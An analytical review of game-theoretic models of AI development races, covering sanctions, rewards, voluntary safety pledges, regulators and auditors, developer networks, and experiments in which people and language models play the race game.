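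The measure of welfare is even more restrictive, since it is the average payoff of the developers themselves. Users, workers and bystanders have no payoffs anywhere in the model or its supplement, so harm to them never counts. Suppose that each developer's disaster costs outsiders *h* times the value of the prize. In a short race, unsafe work then raises total welfare only if p_r is below

(1 − 1/s) / (1 + 2h)

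With *s* = 1.5 and a harm ten times the prize, the upper limit of the innovation zone falls from 33 per cent to 1.6 per cent. The model also omits the benefit to outsiders of getting useful AI sooner, so the right limit could be somewhat higher. But a modest gain in speed is unlikely to make up for the harm from disasters on the scale that worried Armstrong and colleagues.

Han and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In the supplement, they let a disaster also take a fraction γ of a safe rival's payoff, and find that the boundaries for a short race stay the same even when γ is 1. This support is weaker than it seems, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the race and has almost nothing left for the disaster to take. The supplement also leaves the payoff for two unsafe developers unchanged, which would be right if the developers faced a single common disaster.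 If each could independently cause a disaster that ruined both, they would escape only with probability (1 − p_r)², and the dilemma zone for *s* = 1.5 would run from about 0.18 to 0.71.

Adding more developers strengthens the case for regulation. With *N* of them in a short race, the welfare boundary stays at 1 − 1/s, but imitation favours safety only when

p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s)

where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With five developers and *s* = 1.5, the dilemma zone stretches from 0.33 to 0.94. The reason is simple: a single unsafe developer in the group is enough to beat all the safe ones.

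Even a regulator who accepted all the payoffs would struggle to use the model, because nobody can estimate the risk of an AI disaster precisely enough. At *s* = 1.5, the regulator should leave developers alone if the risk is 30 per cent but step in if it is 40 per cent. Han and colleagues acknowledge the lack of data and give it as their reason for building a model. They chose the values of *s*, *b*, *c* and *B* for illustration.

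The first behavioural evidence came from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which people played a version of the race in pairs, with *s* = 1.5 and a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The two higher risks lie on either side of the 2020 model's upper boundary, yet the researchers found no significant difference in how often people chose unsafe work. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe work after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, though this effect was less robust.

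The experiment suggests that people in a race may pay more attention to their rival than to the size of the risk, but it did not test the 2020 model directly. Its prize was smaller relative to the payoffs per round, only winners or those who tied could suffer a setback, and nobody outside the pair could come to harm. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. They found that models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could react very differently to an opponent, and that some could recall the rules but not keep track of the race. Neither study estimates p_r or *s* for a real AI developer.

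## Incentives, voluntary safety pledges and AI governance research, 2021 to 2026

After the 2020 race model, Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Santos looked for ways out of its dilemma zone, which covers risks from 0.33 to 0.78 when unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work. They wanted solutions that would not discourage risk-taking when the risk is below 0.33, where it is preferable in the model.

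### Slowing a rival down

The work on incentives began with *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, published in a journal in January 2021, which models competitors punishing each other. A sanctioning developer always works safely. If its rival worked unsafely in the previous round, it slows the rival and gives up some of its own speed to do so. A real company might sanction a rival by reporting its misconduct to the press or refusing to collaborate with it.

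Suppose that a sanction costs both sides the same amount of speed, *a*. In a short race with a large prize, sanctioning is then risk-dominant over unsafe work when, roughly,

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2a)

With *s* = 1.5, a loss of 1 lowers the upper boundary of the dilemma zone from 0.78 to 0.6. A loss of 1.5 eliminates the zone, because neither developer can then make any progress.

This remedy is odd because, when both developers lose 1 unit of speed, the one imposing the sanction stops while the unsafe one still reaches the prize at a third of its former speed. The sanction works only because the model averages payoffs per round. If it counted total winnings instead, the unsafe developer would lose nothing and the boundary wouldn't move.

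Sanctions are much more powerful when they slow the developer imposing them much less than its rival. If a sanction reduces the rival's speed by 1 and the sanctioning developer's by only 0.3, the sanctioning developer moves at 0.7 and the unsafe one at 0.5, so the safe developer wins the race. Safety can then spread at any level of risk, including in the dilemma zone, where it is needed. But at a risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers would have averaged 0.675 per round (in units of *B*/*W*, as before), while two safe ones average 0.5. By the model's own measure, the sanction has reduced welfare by about a quarter. Han and his co-authors call this over-regulation.

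They also modelled rewards, in which one safe developer gives up some speed to help another go faster. This moves the boundary only if the recipient gains more than the giver loses. If the recipient gains 3 and the giver loses 1.5, rewarding becomes risk-dominant over unsafe work at a risk of 0.44. Rewarders seldom last, though, because safe developers who accept help without giving any do better. Unsafe developers can then displace these free-riders, and rewarders can displace the unsafe developers.

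In the simulations, punishment reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone at least as well as rewards did, except when help was both expensive and very effective. But rewards, unlike punishment, did not suppress unsafe work when the risk was low. The four therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown, and strong sanctions for technologies known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft.

Their case for rewards has a gap because they drew the boundaries of the zones without including rewards. With the same gain and cost, two developers who reward each other earn 1.25 per round, while two unsafe developers earn at most 0.75. Mutual rewards would then be the best outcome at every level of risk, so the persistence of unsafe work when the risk is low counts against rewards.

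### Pledges that developers may refuse

A regulator who wants to punish unsafe work only in the dilemma zone has to know the risk. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, try to avoid this requirement by letting developers choose whether they can be punished. The same four people wrote the paper, with Pereira listed last, and the journal version followed in 2022. Before a race, two developers can pledge to work safely in every round, at a small cost. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer who breaks it can be punished.

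The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Offers to pledge? | If both pledge | If there is no pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioning pledger | Yes | Works safely and punishes a cheat | Works unsafely |
| Lenient pledger | Yes | Works safely and never punishes | Works unsafely |
| Cheat | Yes | Works unsafely | Works unsafely |
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Works unsafely |
| Independent safe developer | No | – | Works safely |

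In one version the competitor imposes the sanction, which reduces the cheat's speed by 1 and the punisher's own speed by either 0.3 or 1. In the other, an outside institution such as the European Union reduces the cheat's speed by 1 or 0.5, and no pledgers impose sanctions. The simulations use 100 developers, with *s* = 1.5, *b* = 4, *c* = 1, a prize of 10,000 and a race of 100 steps.

When competitors did the punishing, open risk-takers dominated at low risk, pledgers who sanctioned others dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and independent safe developers dominated above that. Sanctions without pledges did worse, because low-cost ones suppressed risk-taking in much of the low-risk zone and high-cost ones left a lot of unsafe work in the dilemma zone. Institutional sanctions produced a similar pattern, though the weaker penalty did less to reduce unsafe work in the dilemma zone.

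When a sanctioning pledger meets an open risk-taker, the pledger works unsafely too, so both earn the same from that race. Their payoffs differ only when each meets its own kind. Two pledgers average 0.5 per round (ignoring the cost of the pledge), and two risk-takers average 0.75(1 − p_r). Pledgers therefore do better once the risk p_r exceeds 0.33, which is also where safety starts to raise the developers' welfare, so nobody has to tell developers which zone they are in. At a risk of 0.6, pledgers earn 0.5 and risk-takers earn 0.3. At a risk of 0.2, pledgers still earn 0.5, but risk-takers earn 0.6.

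It also means that safety in this model rests on a threat. A pledger cuts corners whenever a rival refuses to sign.

Cheats are harder to deal with. When there are none, lenient pledgers do as well as those who punish and can replace them by chance. Cheats can then exploit the lenient pledgers. Han and colleagues find that some cheats survive when punishment places a heavy burden on the punisher. They suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as another penalty.

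In Han's 2012 thesis, refusing a deal ended the game, whereas in this model a developer who refuses stays in the race and can win it. The penalty also differs, because it is lost speed and the victim receives no compensation. When a competitor imposes the sanction, the victim bears its cost. But if the sanction costs only 0.3, the punisher wins the whole prize and averages 0.7 per round against a cheat, compared with 0.5 against an honest partner. This gain works much like compensation, and it preserves the temptation to profit from other people's broken promises that worried Han in his thesis.

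Like the 2020 model, the pledge model leaves out harm to outsiders, so developers would still refuse pledges up to a risk of 33 per cent, however much damage a disaster did to everyone else. It also covers only pledges between two developers. In a larger group that needed everyone's agreement, one refusal could send all of them back to unsafe work. Han and colleagues leave group pledges to future research.

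### Pledges and competition law

Han and colleagues compare their pledges with the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise in advance to share enormous profits with society. They argue that the clause would need a lot of new legal machinery, whereas ordinary contracts could enforce safety pledges. Their argument assumes that the law lets competitors bind one another through such contracts. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported on a lawsuit alleging that AI companies' support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors.

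An allegation does not establish that anything illegal happened, and public support for a slowdown is a much looser commitment than a signed pledge. But a contract would be easier to challenge legally, and a court would not enforce it if it found it illegal. In the race model, safe work is slower by definition, so every safety pledge is also an agreement to slow down. Real companies could make narrower promises, such as publishing safety test results, which might delay them very little.

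Without enforcement, a cheat in the pledge model is in the same position as an unsafe developer in the original race, and the boundary between pledgers and cheats returns to 0.78. The institutional version looks more promising, since a public authority could set the terms and punish breaches. Neither this punishment nor a loss of reputation would need a contract.

A deeper problem is that the model's measure of welfare cannot distinguish a safety pact from a cartel. A pledge counts as a success if it raises the two developers' earnings, and two companies that agreed to hold back a product and share the market could pass the same test. Telling them apart would require counting what customers lose by waiting and what the public gains from fewer disasters, and the model includes neither.

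### When some developers have many more rivals

In these models, all developers are alike and each competes with all the others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos, Pereira and two others, 2020) drops the assumption that everyone competes with everyone. It places up to 1,024 developers on a network, where each one races only against its neighbours and copies only them.

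The results hardly changed on a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, but they changed a lot on scale-free networks, where most developers have few links and a small number of hubs have very many. In short races, these networks made unsafe work much rarer in the dilemma zone, especially when a developer's neighbours were also linked to one another. In long races, they encouraged risk-taking where it is preferable in the model, and occasionally where it isn't.

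Hubs have this effect because the simulation adds up a developer's earnings from all its races, so a hub earns far more than its neighbours, and they copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours, the results returned to roughly those for the grid, so the effect depends on hubs earning more.

They then made some of the most connected developers always work safely. In a short race, a few such developers greatly reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone but had less effect at low risk. In a long race, making only the most connected developer (0.1 per cent of the population) work safely was enough to make everyone do so in most runs, even at risk levels that favour risk-taking in the model.

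This only partly answers the objection that real developers are not identical. The simulated developers have different numbers of rivals, but unsafe work is equally fast and equally dangerous for all of them. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, by contrast, teams had different capabilities. A race between a few leading AI companies also has too few participants to form a network of hubs and small competitors. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest making the network more unequal to ease the pressures of the race, but a competition authority would find this hard to do.

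### Who checks the regulators?

From 2023, Han's group at Teesside paid more attention to the people who oversee developers. Han is an author of the papers described below on auditors, trust in regulation and monitoring, but Pereira is not.

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) extend the race model to regulatory markets, a proposal in which governments set safety targets and companies must hire private regulators to show that they meet them. Careful inspection costs these regulators more than it earns them, so a government might offer them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. But companies see how good their regulator is before they decide how to behave, so a regulator good enough to deter them catches no one and earns no bounty.

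Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe work. In their model, a careful regulator loses 1 per company without government support, while a careless one breaks even. If careful inspection deters unsafe work and the government notices every miss, any payment above 1 makes care worthwhile. The government therefore still needs enough expertise to detect what regulators miss.

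A year later, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, added users, who decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt. In the basic version enforcement costs them money and brings in nothing, so they don't bother, and even severe fines for unsafe developers make no difference. If the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers, what a regulator gains by enforcing the rules becomes

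−c_R + x(1 − y)(r − v)

where c_R is the cost of enforcement, *x* the share of users who trust, *y* the share of developers who work safely, *r* the reward and *v* the cost of punishing someone. As *y* approaches 1, only the cost is left. The reward thus has the same fault as a bounty, and it produces only some safe development.

Alternatively, users can withhold trust from regulators with a bad record. A regulator that enforces the rules then keeps its funding, and it still gains from enforcing them when every developer is safe, as long as enough users trust it and the funding exceeds the cost of enforcement. In effect, users take on the role that Bova and colleagues give to the government. They would need reliable information about how regulators had performed.

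Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, treat trust as checking an AI system less often, because each check takes time or money. In their simulations, populations end up with unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that nearly everyone uses, or safe AI that nearly everyone uses. The last outcome requires a penalty for unsafe work that exceeds the cost of safety, and checks that take little enough time or money for users to make them at least occasionally. If users trust developers completely, developers can shift more and more risk onto them.

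*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators to a model of users, developers and regulators. Commentators can investigate developers and so act as a "soft" form of regulation. The paper also has language models play all four roles, to compare their choices with the predictions of game theory.

### People and language models as players

Experiments with people give some reason to doubt the sharp boundaries in these models. To interpret their race experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. Pham and colleagues report that its main setting predicts unsafe choices 99 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent of the time when it is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. Participants, however, often chose unsafe work at all three levels. The model can reproduce this broad pattern,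 but only if its players respond weakly to what they earn. It fitted best with more random switching and with β, which sets the strength of that response, at 0.01 instead of 2.

In the first five rounds, the seven language models that Pham and colleagues compared with people chose unsafe work between 17 per cent of the time (GPT-5-nano) and 83 per cent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite), while people chose it 56 per cent of the time. It is unclear how much of the models' behaviour is strategic. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Simulations that use language models in place of people or companies need a test like this before anyone draws policy conclusions from them.

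### Reception in AI governance

Han's network now extends well beyond Lisbon and Brussels. Most of Pham's co-authors are at universities in Ho Chi Minh City. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda on societies of people and AI systems. Han's co-authors on the paper include Lenaerts and researchers from Google DeepMind and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, but not Pereira. The paper cites *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a broad report by Lewis Hammond, Han and many others on the dangers of interacting AI systems.

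In the agenda, which cites the 2020 race model, Han and colleagues acknowledge that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races, although open and proprietary AI models already coexist. They add that these models neglect users and the wider social setting. But they still keep the assumption that makes the case for risk-taking look strongest, which is that many of the worst risks may fall first on AI's developers and immediate users.

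The group also presents this research as part of the study of morality. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* describes the race papers as another application of its authors' earlier work on incentives and commitment.

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026), which comes from outside this line of research, cites the race model, Bova and colleagues' work on auditors and the research on trust as examples of evolutionary game theory applied to AI governance. It studies a different problem, whether users will abandon an AI system that seeks their approval for one that tries to minimise harm. Its players also copy one another according to differences in payoff, but that method was already standard when Han wrote his thesis. The paper does not use the race, the dilemma zone or the pledges.
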